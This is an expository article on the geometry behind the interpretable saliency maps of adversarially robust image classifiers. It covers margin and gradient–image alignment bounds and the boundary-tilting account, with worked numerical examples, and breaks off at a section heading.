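# Margins and gradient–input alignment: geometric explanations of why robust classifiers have interpretable saliency maps

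## Saliency maps, margins and the observation to be explained

A saliency map shows how strongly a classifier's output depends on each pixel of its input image. The simplest kind is a gradient, with one number for every pixel value. For ordinary neural networks, the map tends to look like static. For networks that can withstand adversarial perturbations (small changes to an image, chosen to cause a misclassification), it often looks like the image itself, with recognizable edges and outlines. The usual methods for making a network robust aren't explicitly designed to produce this resemblance, and researchers have offered several kinds of explanation for it. Geometric explanations use the distance from an image to the surface where the predicted class changes, the tilt of that surface, and the positions of the classes relative to each other.

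### The gradient as a picture

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values, x, which has 150,528 entries for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and during training a loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. The logits, probabilities and loss all depend on the pixels, so each has a derivative with respect to x, called an input gradient.

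Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made the saliency map from the gradient, starting with a linear example. If the logit of a class is ⟨w, x⟩ + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the entries of the gradient. They took the absolute value of each entry, kept the largest across the three color channels at each pixel, and displayed the result. This requires a single backward pass through the network.

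Later authors compute saliency maps from different gradients. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, use the gradient of the predicted class's logit and keep the signs, which suits a geometric treatment because a signed gradient is a direction in the space of images. Others plot the gradient of the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, the choice hardly matters because all these gradients lie along the same line. With a thousand classes, the loss gradient combines the gradients of many logits, so the two maps can differ.

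A single raw gradient map from an ordinary network is usually hard to read. Such maps do carry some information, and the 2013 maps were good enough to help locate objects after averaging over ten crops of each image. One common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Another, integrated gradients, averages it along a path from a blank baseline to the image. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, were suspicious of such remedies because a smoothed map hides any real sensitivity the network has to scattered background pixels. They suggested that the noise might be a fault of the network rather than of the map, and that the same fault might make the network easy to fool.

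### Adversarial perturbations and the margin

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, and the decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) reviews adversarial robustness from this geometric perspective and describes two common versions of an adversarial perturbation. One is the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary, and the other is the change that raises the loss most within a fixed budget ε. Both depend on how the size of a change is measured. The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, while the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so under an ℓ∞ budget an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε.

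The margin turns the first version into a number. Write F(x) for the predicted class. The margin is

ρ(x) = inf { ‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x) },

the length of the shortest perturbation e that changes the prediction or, put differently, the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. The true label does not appear in the definition, so even a misclassified image has a margin. And the margin connects directly to the attacker's budget: no perturbation shorter than ε changes the prediction exactly when ρ(x) is at least ε.

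A linear classifier with two classes predicts one class when ⟨x, z⟩ + b is positive and the other when it is negative, and its margin is |⟨x, z⟩ + b| / ‖z‖. For example, an "image" of two pixels, x = (2, 1), with weights z = (3, 4) and b = 0, gives the output 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. The weight vector has length 5, so the margin is 2. The shortest route to the boundary is directly opposite to the weight vector, and subtracting 2·(0.6, 0.8) from x gives (0.8, −0.6), where the output is zero. Multiplying z by ten multiplies the output by ten but leaves the margin at 2. The margin depends on the ratio of the output's size to the length of the gradient z, so a large output or a small gradient does not by itself mean that the boundary is far away.

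The same geometry explains why networks that fail under tiny adversarial changes can withstand a great deal of random noise. Only the part of a perturbation that lies along z brings a linear classifier closer to its boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/388 of its length along any given line, so random noise has to be hundreds of times longer than the adversarial perturbation to have the same effect. Deep networks show a similar gap between random and adversarial perturbations.

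For a deep network there is no formula for ρ(x). Researchers estimate it from the length of the shortest attack they can find, which is never less than the true distance, or by treating the network as linear around x.

### Two ways to make a network robust

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

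min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss, E for the average over the data, and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner step searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. In practice, projected gradient descent (PGD) does this search. It starts from a random perturbation in S and takes a series of small steps that raise the loss, bringing the perturbation back into S after each one. The outer step updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. PGD might miss the worst perturbation, but when Mądry and his coauthors restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly.

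The method works, at a price. In Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3% and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 90.9% to 80.5%. (CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes.)

The other method penalizes the gradient directly. It adds a term to the ordinary loss,

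L(x, y) + λ ‖∇L(x, y)‖²,

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is first-order. A small perturbation e changes the loss by about ⟨∇L, e⟩, which is never more than ‖∇L‖ times ‖e‖, so a network with a short loss gradient gives a small attack little to work with. Ross and Doshi-Velez trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun, who called it double backpropagation. To reduce a penalty on a gradient, training has to differentiate the gradient again. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training came closer to tripling it.

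The penalty depends on the gradient's length, not its direction. The adversarial training objective has no gradient term, only the loss on perturbed images. Neither objective has a term that favors gradients resembling the object in the image, such as a dog.

### What the first studies saw

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared four kinds of network: ordinary, adversarially trained, trained with the gradient penalty, and trained by defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the softened outputs of an earlier copy of itself. They used images of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters in assorted fonts (notMNIST). For each network they plotted the input gradient of a measure of how far the prediction is from a uniform guess. The resulting map shows which pixels, if changed, would make the network more or less certain.

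The two authors judged by eye that the maps of the gradient-penalized networks were smoother and made more sense as explanations, and wrote that they "cannot make any quantitative claims". In a small pilot study, they had 11 people rate adversarial examples, not gradient maps. On MNIST, people took 16.4% of the adversarial images made for the penalized network to be the attack's target digit, against 2.0% for the ordinary network. This is indirect evidence about the gradients, since the attacks follow them.

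Adversarial training helped less in this comparison, and its maps seemed only slightly more interpretable than ordinary ones. A year later, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported a much stronger effect from the same general method. It plotted the gradient of the loss for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks lined up with edges and other features that a person would notice, while those of the ordinary networks showed no coherent pattern. The attack used in training may explain the disagreement, since Ross and Doshi-Velez trained on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed in a single gradient step, while Tsipras and his coauthors used the stronger multi-step search.

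This evidence was also visual. Tsipras and colleagues clipped extreme gradient values and rescaled the rest for display, but otherwise left the gradients unchanged, and they called their experiments "only exploratory". Their second observation is harder to attribute to how gradients are displayed. When they let an attack go far beyond the perturbation budget used in training, the images it produced for robust networks began to look like members of another class, while those for ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the original.

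They also reasoned that because people ignore tiny changes to pixels, a network that has learned to ignore them too should be closer to human vision. This explanation of the maps is incomplete. Insensitivity to small changes implies that the gradient should be short, but it doesn't determine the gradient's direction, which is what the map shows.

Later work has built on this effect. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a motivation for using the internal features of robust networks to generate counterfactual images, which are images meaningfully altered so that a classifier assigns them to another class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses the input gradients of an adversarially trained classifier to correct an image generator's intermediate steps. Researchers are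 still studying why the effect occurs. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) calls the observation surprising because adversarial training does not explicitly optimize for interpretability or gradient structure.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Writers often call the saliency maps of robust networks "more interpretable" without explaining what they mean. The phrase can refer to at least three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

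The map may resemble the input. Viewers notice this first, and it is the easiest claim to quantify. Etmann and colleagues use the inner product between image and gradient, the alignment measure on which the margin account is based. They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Most of the background in MNIST images has the value zero, so the map's values there add nothing to the inner product, even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke at that spot. A handwritten 3, for example, differs from an 8 mainly by missing strokes. Conversely, a map that copied the input image would resemble it perfectly but reveal nothing about why the network chose one class over another.

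The map may instead highlight what distinguishes the classes, which is how Simonyan and colleagues described their maps. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tests this with BlockMNIST, an artificial dataset in which the informative block is at the top of some images and elsewhere in others. The gradients of ordinary networks highlight the informative block in a given image, but also the position where it appears in other images. The paper calls this feature leakage.

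The strictest reading is faithfulness, meaning that the map shows what the network uses. A noisy map can be faithful in this sense, because if an ordinary network's output depends on thousands of scattered pixels, an accurate map will look speckled. This was Ross and Doshi-Velez's worry about smoothing.

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly improved people's ratings of plain gradient maps but barely changed the maps' measured faithfulness. They showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision maps from different networks, without revealing which was which. On a five-point scale for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, ordinary networks averaged 2.08 and adversarially trained ones 2.99. Ratings of trust rose from 2.02 to 3.08. To measure faithfulness, they removed the pixels a map ranked highest and tracked how quickly accuracy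 fell, with higher scores for more faithful maps. The plain gradient's score went from 0.22 to 0.21 on a dataset of clothing images, from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Integrated gradients improved more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on the ImageNet subset.

Geometric explanations are most directly about resemblance and discrimination between classes. They derive the gradient's direction from the classifier's boundary and the positions of the data points, without modeling how images are distributed. Manifold and score explanations start from a model of that distribution. Manifold explanations relate the gradient to the data manifold, the thin surface near which real images are assumed to lie, and score explanations relate it to the score, the direction in which the probability density of images rises fastest.

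## The margin account: a distant boundary forces the gradient towards the image

Training a network to ignore small changes to an image shortens its gradient but doesn't by itself determine the gradient's direction. Etmann and colleagues argue that the margin also constrains the direction, because in a simple enough classifier the decision boundary can be far from an image only if the gradient is aligned with the image. Their argument is exact for linear classifiers and for neural networks without biases. For other networks it is approximate, and the error terms can be large.

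### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin is the size of the output divided by the length of the weight vector w, which is also the gradient at every image. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: a perturbation e changes the output by at most ‖e‖ times ‖w‖, and by that much only when e is parallel to w. Without a bias, the output is ⟨x, w⟩ and the margin is

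ρ(x) = |⟨x, w⟩| / ‖w‖.

An inner product is also the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If δ is the angle between the image and the weight vector, then ⟨x, w⟩ = ‖x‖ ‖w‖ cos δ, and the formula becomes

ρ(x) = ‖x‖ |cos δ|.

The length of w has dropped out. For a given image, the margin depends only on the angle between the image and the gradient.

The two-pixel image x = (3, 4) has length 5. The weights w = (4, −2.9) give the output 12 − 11.6 = 0.4. Dividing this by the length of w, about 4.94, gives a margin of 0.08, and dividing the margin by the length of x gives a cosine of 0.016. As a saliency map, these weights look nothing like the image, because they have opposite signs at two pixels of similar brightness. The weights w = (1, 1) put the image in the same class, with an output of 7, a margin of 4.95 and a cosine of 0.99.

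Without a bias, the boundary passes through the origin, which is the all-zero image. The origin, the image being classified and the boundary point nearest to that image form a right triangle whose longest side is the image vector. The margin is the side from the image to the boundary, so it can't exceed the length of the image vector, and it reaches that length only when the gradient is parallel to the image.

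Etmann and colleagues turn this into a measure of resemblance for classifiers in general. If g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit, the alignment is

α(x) = |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖.

Dividing α(x) by ‖x‖ gives the absolute cosine between image and gradient. Because the sign is dropped, a map that is the photographic negative of the image scores as high as a copy of it. For the linear classifier above, α(x) equals ρ(x).

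### What a bias changes

Adding a bias b changes the output to ⟨x, w⟩ + b and the margin to |⟨x, w⟩ + b| / ‖w‖. The gradient is still w, so the alignment remains |⟨x, w⟩| / ‖w‖, which generally differs from the margin.

A bias term can change the margin without changing the alignment. Adding a bias of 24.4 to the badly aligned weights (4, −2.9) raises the output from 0.4 to 24.8 and the margin from 0.08 to 5.02, but the cosine stays at 0.016. The boundary is now distant, yet the saliency map still looks nothing like the image. Conversely, the weights (1, 1) with a bias of −6.9 have a cosine of 0.99 but a margin of only 0.07.

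Etmann and colleagues handle the bias in two ways. One is an inequality,

ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖,

which is informative when the last term is small. The other is to move the image. If ξ = x + (b/‖w‖)(w/‖w‖), then ρ(x) = α(ξ) exactly, because the shift adds b to the inner product. Every image shifts by the same vector, which amounts to sliding the data until the boundary passes through the origin.

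In the example with a bias of 24.4, the second method gives a shifted image ξ of about (7.0, 1.1), whose cosine with w is 0.71. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because all of the improvement comes from adding a multiple of w to the image.

### Several classes and curved boundaries

A deep network has one logit per class and no single weight vector, so both the margin and the alignment need more general definitions. Write Ψᵢ for the logit of the predicted class i and Ψⱼ for that of a rival j. The boundary between the two classes is where their logits are equal. If the logits were exactly affine (linear plus a constant) around x, the distance to this boundary would be the difference between the logits divided by the length of that difference's gradient. The smallest such distance is the linearized margin:

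ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of (Ψᵢ(x) − Ψⱼ(x)) / ‖∇Ψᵢ(x) − ∇Ψⱼ(x)‖.

The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-largest logit. Suppose the three largest logits are 10, 8 and 5, and the gradient differences between the top class and the other two have lengths 1 and 10, respectively. The boundary with the second-place class is then at distance (10 − 8)/1 = 2, and the boundary with the third-place class is at distance (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5.

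The formula suits ReLU networks, in which each unit replaces negative values with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, all the logits are affine functions of the pixels. Etmann and colleagues prove that ρ̃(x) equals the true margin ρ(x) if the affine region around x extends at least as far as the boundary. They note that this condition typically fails in practice. *FAR* (2020), which is about making saliency maps resistant to attack, objects to the alignment argument on the same grounds. The theorems below are about ρ̃ and apply to ρ only to the extent that the linear approximation is accurate.

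The approximation seems decent. In Etmann and colleagues' experiments, ρ̃ closely tracked the length of the shortest attack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used ρ̃ as a baseline for ranking networks by robustness. On image classification, this ranking agreed with one based on actual attacks on 79% of pairs of networks on average, where guessing would give 50%. The test was demanding because the linearized margins came from only ten unlabeled photographs at a time, showing faces or places unrelated to the networks' task.

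The matching measure of resemblance uses the same pair of classes. Let j be the nearest rival and g† = ∇Ψᵢ − ∇Ψⱼ. The binarized alignment is

α†(x) = |⟨x, g†⟩| / ‖g†‖.

The distinction between α and α† matters because predictions depend only on differences between logits. Adding the same function ⟨c, x⟩ to every logit, for any pattern c, leaves every prediction, probability and margin unchanged. It also leaves g† unchanged, but the single-logit gradient g becomes g + c. The choice of c could therefore make the usual saliency map look like a face or like static without changing the classifier's behavior. So the margin can constrain α† directly, but can constrain α only with an extra assumption about how g and g† are related.

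### Networks without biases

A function f is one-homogeneous if f(ax) = a f(x) for every a above zero. ReLU networks without biases have this property. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the result of each weight matrix by the same number, and because the signs don't change, each ReLU zeroes the same entries as before and passes the rest through. Pooling layers and skip connections also preserve the property. Doubling every pixel value of an input to such a network doubles every logit, so the prediction stays the same.

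Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions converts this into a statement about gradients. Differentiate both sides of f(ax) = a f(x) with respect to a, then set a to 1. The left side becomes ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ and the right side becomes f(x), so

f(x) = ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩.

Etmann and colleagues prove the theorem differently, by integrating the gradient along the ray from the origin to x. Their proof assumes that the derivative is continuous away from the origin, which isn't true of ReLU networks. The shorter argument needs a derivative only at x, and a ReLU network has one at almost every point.

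The difference between two one-homogeneous logits is also one-homogeneous, so Ψᵢ(x) − Ψⱼ(x) = ⟨x, g†⟩. Substituting this into the linearized margin gives

ρ̃(x) = ⟨x, g†⟩ / ‖g†‖ = α†(x).

A small network illustrates the equality. Let the logit of class A be ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) and that of class B be 2·ReLU(x₁). At the image (3, 4) they are 11 and 6, so the network predicts A with a lead of 5. The two gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 0), and their difference g† is (−1, 2). The inner product of g† with the image is −3 + 8 = 5, which matches the lead. Dividing by √5, the length of g†, gives 2.24 for both the linearized margin and the binarized alignment. The linearization is exact here. The nearest boundary point is (4, 2), where both logits are 8, and its distance from the image is also 2.24.

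The same example shows how much α can differ from α†. The gradient of A's logit alone is (1, 2), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the image and gives an alignment of 4.92. The cosine between g† and the image is only 0.45.

Practical networks can do without biases. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained three architectures on ImageNet with every bias removed. Top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's five best guesses) fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16, and from 92.6% to 91.1% for a variant of ResNet-50. Reducing the contrast of the images sharply lowered the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy but had no effect on the bias-free one, as homogeneity requires.

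Measurements by Hesse and colleagues also suggest that ordinary networks are far from this ideal. In a bias-free network, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline should give the same map as multiplying each pixel by its gradient, because the gradient is constant along the ray from the origin. The average relative difference between the two maps was at most 1.2% in bias-free networks, but between 79% and 98% in the ordinary versions.

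### The bias term in ordinary networks

Scaling the pixels and the biases together still scales the output. Euler's theorem therefore applies to ordinary ReLU networks too, provided the biases count as additional inputs. The result is a decomposition of each logit into two parts:

Ψᵢ(x) = ⟨x, ∇Ψᵢ(x)⟩ + βᵢ(x), where βᵢ(x) = Σₖ bₖ ∂Ψᵢ/∂bₖ.

∇ is still the derivative with respect to the pixels, and the sum runs over all the network's biases bₖ. Etmann and colleagues derive the decomposition by constructing a homogeneous function that agrees with the logit at x and whose biases grow in proportion to the length of the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, reached the same formula by treating the biases as inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked it numerically and found a discrepancy of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which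 is rounding error.

Within one affine region, βᵢ is the constant intercept of the affine function the network computes. In the two-pixel network, changing A's logit to ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) raises it from 11 to 12. The lead over B is now 6, with 5 from the image and 1 from the bias. The margin rises to 2.68, while the binarized alignment stays at 2.24. If the bias is −4 instead, the lead falls to 5 − 4 = 1 and the margin to 0.45, but the alignment is still 2.24.

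In a real network the intercept may be substantial. It includes the running means that batch normalization layers subtract from the network's internal values. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

Biases may matter less for inputs with large values, since multiplying an image by *a* affects the comparison between logits in the same way as dividing every bias by *a*. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, for networks with random weights, the gradient at inputs of sufficiently large norm is very likely to be close to that of the same network with its biases set to zero. But training can make biases important at whatever scale the images have, so this theorem gives little guidance about a trained classifier.

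### The two bounds

With β† = βᵢ − βⱼ for the intercept of the logit difference, and u† = g†/‖g†‖ for its gradient scaled to length one, the decomposition gives an exact formula for the linearized margin:

ρ̃(x) = ⟨x, u†⟩ + β†/‖g†‖.

Taking absolute values leads to the first part of Etmann and colleagues' Theorem 2:

ρ̃(x) ≤ α†(x) + |β†| / ‖g†‖.

The last part is the bias term, a distance that measures how much the intercept contributes to the margin or takes away from it. To reach the ordinary saliency map, they replace u† with u = g/‖g‖, the scaled gradient of the predicted logit, and use Cauchy–Schwarz to limit the damage:

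ρ̃(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ ‖u† − u‖ + |β†| / ‖g†‖.

The middle part is a mismatch term. It grows with the angle between the two gradients and with the length of the image.

Etmann and colleagues state these results as upper limits on the margin. Turned around, the first inequality is a lower limit on the alignment:

α†(x) ≥ ρ̃(x) − |β†| / ‖g†‖.

In this form, a distant boundary forces the gradient towards the image as long as the right-hand side is positive. Since ρ̃ is the lead of the predicted class divided by ‖g†‖, the right-hand side is positive exactly when the lead is larger than |β†|. Otherwise the inequality holds trivially, because an alignment is never negative.

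The gradient can be well aligned even when the bound is vacuous. In the two-pixel network with a bias of +1, the bound is 2.68 − 0.45, or 2.24 when computed from unrounded values, which exactly equals the true alignment. With a bias of −4, the bound falls to 0.45 − 1.79 = −1.34, although the alignment is unchanged. A negative intercept reduces the predicted class's lead, so the image has to contribute more than the whole lead. A large positive intercept is the problem, because it can supply the entire lead and make the boundary distant without any contribution from the image.

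Shortening the gradient doesn't rule this out. If training halves ‖g†‖ while the lead and the intercept stay the same, the margin doubles, but so does the bias term. For the alignment to grow in step with the margin, the image's share of the lead has to stay the same. This is an empirical question. In Etmann and colleagues' experiments, the share rose with robustness on ImageNet but eventually dropped on MNIST.

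The mismatch term is a more serious weakness. In the two-pixel network without biases, g and g† are 53 degrees apart, so the mismatch term is 4.47, twice the margin of 2.24, and the bound does not constrain α. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that the right-hand sides may be much larger than the margin when the image and its gradient are nearly perpendicular. They present the inequalities mainly as an explanation of how alignment and margin can differ.

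Their Theorem 3 extends the idea of moving the image. Let ξ = x + (β†/‖g†‖) u†, which makes ρ̃(x) = ⟨ξ, u†⟩ exactly. Let v be the gradient of Ψᵢ at the shifted image ξ, scaled to length one. Then

ρ̃(x) ≤ |⟨ξ, v⟩| + ‖ξ‖ ‖u† − v‖.

If the network still assigns ξ to class i, the first term on the right is α(ξ). The bias term has gone, but an error remains because the gradient may change between x and ξ, and because the gradient of one logit may differ from the gradient of the logit difference. The theorem is relevant to the original observation only if ξ still looks like x. Even then, as in the linear example, some of the alignment at ξ may be an artifact of the shift, which adds a multiple of the gradient to the image.

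### Explanation or restatement

The abstract of Etmann's doctoral thesis, on the University of Bremen's page *Christian Etmann*, presents alignment as an explanation for the better saliency maps of robust networks. A skeptic could reply that the theory explains nothing in the case where it is exact, that of bias-free networks. In these networks, the linearized margin and the binarized alignment are the same fraction with its numerator written in two ways. Euler's theorem guarantees that they are equal in any such network, including an untrained one or one whose saliency maps look like static.

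Nor does the value of this fraction determine what the map looks like. Any gradient direction has a part along the image and a part perpendicular to it:

u† = c · x/‖x‖ + √(1 − c²) · r,

where r has length one and is perpendicular to x. In a bias-free network the margin fixes c, which is ρ̃(x)/‖x‖. It places no restriction on r, which could be an outline of the object or pure noise.

The best defense is that the equality rules out another way of becoming robust. In general, a network could increase its margins by keeping its logits the same and shortening its gradient, without changing the gradient's direction. A bias-free network can't do this. Its lead over the nearest rival is ⟨x, g†⟩, so halving the gradient also halves the lead and leaves the margin unchanged. The only way to increase the linearized margin at a given image is to turn g† towards that image. This constrains robust training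 and supplies part of the link between insensitivity and direction that was missing from Tsipras and his coauthors' explanation. But it supplies that part only for c, and the defense does not address r.

Causation may also run in the other direction, with aligning gradients to images making a network robust. Etmann and colleagues suggested a penalty to encourage alignment but warned that it would also shorten the gradient, which improves robustness by itself. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, avoid that problem by rewarding the cosine between a layer's values and the gradient of the loss with respect to them, since a cosine doesn't depend on length. They report that on CIFAR-10 their small convolutional networks beat standard adversarial training by up to 15.2% under an adaptive version of PGD and by up to 24.7% under a single-step attack.

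This is only weak support for the margin account. *DeepDefense* argues that if the loss gradient is parallel to the image, a perturbation perpendicular to the image doesn't change the loss to first order. This argument doesn't cover perturbations along the image. The alignment was also much weaker on new data, with the first-layer cosine averaging 0.94 on training images and 0.47 on test images in the network with the reward on that layer only. In a bias-free network with the usual cross-entropy loss, the inner product between a correctly classified image and its loss gradient is negative, because scaling up the image increases the correct class's lead. Lin and colleagues instead train with a squared-error loss and push the cosine towards +1, so their networks may be robust for a different reason.

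### How small the cosine is

Substituting realistic numbers into the equality reveals a different problem. The estimates below are new calculations based on Etmann and colleagues' formulas, not results from their paper.

An ImageNet-sized image has 150,528 values. If these lie between 0 and 1 and have a root mean square of about 0.5, the image's length is 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. A margin of 3 is respectable for a robust network on this scale. When Wang and colleagues attacked a set of ImageNet classifiers with a Euclidean budget of 2, the most robust one kept its correct prediction on 75% of the images. In a bias-free network, a margin of 3 corresponds to a cosine of 3/194, or about 0.015, between the gradient and the image.

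A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the image. The robust gradient's cosine is six times as large, but the gradient is still 89.1 degrees away from the image, with 99.98% of its squared length perpendicular to the image. By the same arithmetic, a bias-free network's gradient is better aligned than a typical random direction only where the margin exceeds the root mean square of the pixel values, which is 0.5 here.

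A cosine of 0.015 would be hard to see. If the perpendicular part r were pure static, the image's contribution to the map at a typical pixel would be about one sixty-fifth the size of the noise. The eye can average over neighboring pixels, but it would need about 4,200 values to make the signal as large as the noise, or a patch roughly 37 pixels on a side in a color image. At best, a viewer might make out a coarse six-by-six mosaic. The maps of robust networks show recognizable edges, so most of what people see in them must come from r.

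The length of the image also makes the bound on the ordinary saliency map too loose to be useful. With ‖x‖ at 194, the mismatch term exceeds a margin of 3 once the angle between g and g† exceeds about 0.9 degrees. If the gradients of the predicted class and its rival were perpendicular and equally long, g and g† would be 45 degrees apart and the mismatch term would be about 148.

One defense of the account is that a saliency map can strongly resemble an image even when the cosine between them is small. The inner product compares raw values pixel by pixel, so large flat areas and overall brightness weigh heavily in it. Subtracting a constant from every pixel also changes it. People, however, readily recognize objects in line drawings. A map that marked only a dog's outlines would look like the dog but have a small cosine with the photograph, because it would be zero almost everywhere.

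Wang and colleagues' results fit this view. They reduce the image and the loss gradient to maps of where the sharpest local changes occur, and measure how well these maps match instead of comparing raw values. Ranking networks by this score agreed with the attack-based ranking on 84% of pairs on average, against 74% for the linearized margin. These averages include language models that take images as input, for which a margin isn't well defined. On image classification alone, the figures are 87% and 79%. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's values, without changing the values, lowered the overall agreement from 84% to 62%, so the gradient's spatial arrangement evidently carries information about robustness. The comparison with the linearized margin is less clean, because they chose their score's settings from 4,608 candidates, picking those that spread the networks furthest apart.

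This defense supports the observation more than the theory. If people respond to edges, the resemblance they notice isn't the quantity that the margin controls, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe a general theoretical connection between this structural kind of alignment and robustness as an open challenge. The margin account gives a reason for a robust gradient to lean slightly towards the image. An explanation of the visible outlines has to account for the other 99.98% of the gradient and for why robust training removes the noise from it.

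## The boundary-tilting account: noisy gradients come from directions in which the data barely vary

In a bias-free network, the margin determines how much of the gradient lies along the image, but it doesn't constrain the rest, which is nearly all of the gradient. Boundary tilting is a proposal about what the rest consists of in an ordinary network. Tanay and Griffin (2016) developed it in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* to explain why small perturbations fool classifiers, not why saliency maps look noisy. But the gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so explaining where the weights point also explains what the saliency map shows.

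### Why being "too linear" is not enough

Tanay and Griffin set out to replace an explanation that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in 2014. If a linear classifier takes n pixels as input and its weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the output by εmn. When n is large, invisible changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the output, so linear behavior in high dimensions would be enough to produce adversarial examples.

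Tanay and Griffin object that the output is also a sum over n pixels, so it grows with n too, and the ratio of the change to the output stays the same. They checked this on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, which they enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary at a distance from the training points. It misclassified 2.7% of digits at both sizes. The perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31 in Euclidean length, roughly in proportion to the length of the images, and was just as visible at the larger size.

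They also constructed a problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on these images gives the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. Moving an image from the black class along the weight vector turns its right half gray at the decision boundary and white beyond it, so a person would agree with the new label. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

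### Mirror images and the deviation angle

Real images occupy a small part of pixel space. A boundary can separate two classes cleanly within that part and still run close beside the data, in directions that no image ever takes. To measure how far this has gone, Tanay and Griffin reflect images through the boundary. Let c be the classifier's weight vector scaled to length one, and d(x) the signed distance from x to the boundary. The mirror image of x is

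m(x) = x − 2 d(x) c.

The mirror image of a picture lies directly across the boundary, at the same distance on the other side. In the half-noise problem, the mirror image of any black-sided picture is a white-sided one with the same noise. Tanay and Griffin's strict condition for the absence of adversarial examples is that reflection must turn each class into the other.

Few real classes meet this condition, so they relax it and compare only the class means, i and j. The nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a point to the class with the closer mean, reflects i exactly onto j. Its weight vector points from one mean to the other, and b denotes that vector scaled to length one. For any other linear classifier, the adversarial strength is

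s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

It is zero when the mirror image of one mean is the other mean, and it approaches a right angle when the mirror image is very close to the original mean.

When the boundary passes midway between the means, the formula becomes simpler. Let 2R be the distance between the means and δ the deviation angle, which is the angle between c and b. The point i is R cos δ from the boundary and therefore 2R cos δ from its mirror image m(i). The points i, j and m(i) form a right triangle whose longest side is 2R and whose angle at i is δ. The remaining side is 2R sin δ, the ratio of the two shorter sides is tan δ, and the adversarial strength is δ.

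For example, suppose images have two pixels and the class means are (−5, 0) and (5, 0), with the origin at their midpoint. The nearest-centroid weights are (1, 0), and each mean is 5 from the boundary. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), that distance is 3. The mirror image of (−5, 0) across this second boundary is (−1.4, 4.8), which is 6 from (−5, 0) and 8 from (5, 0). The arctangent of 8/6 is about 53 degrees, which is also the angle between the two weight vectors.

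### Why tilting costs almost nothing

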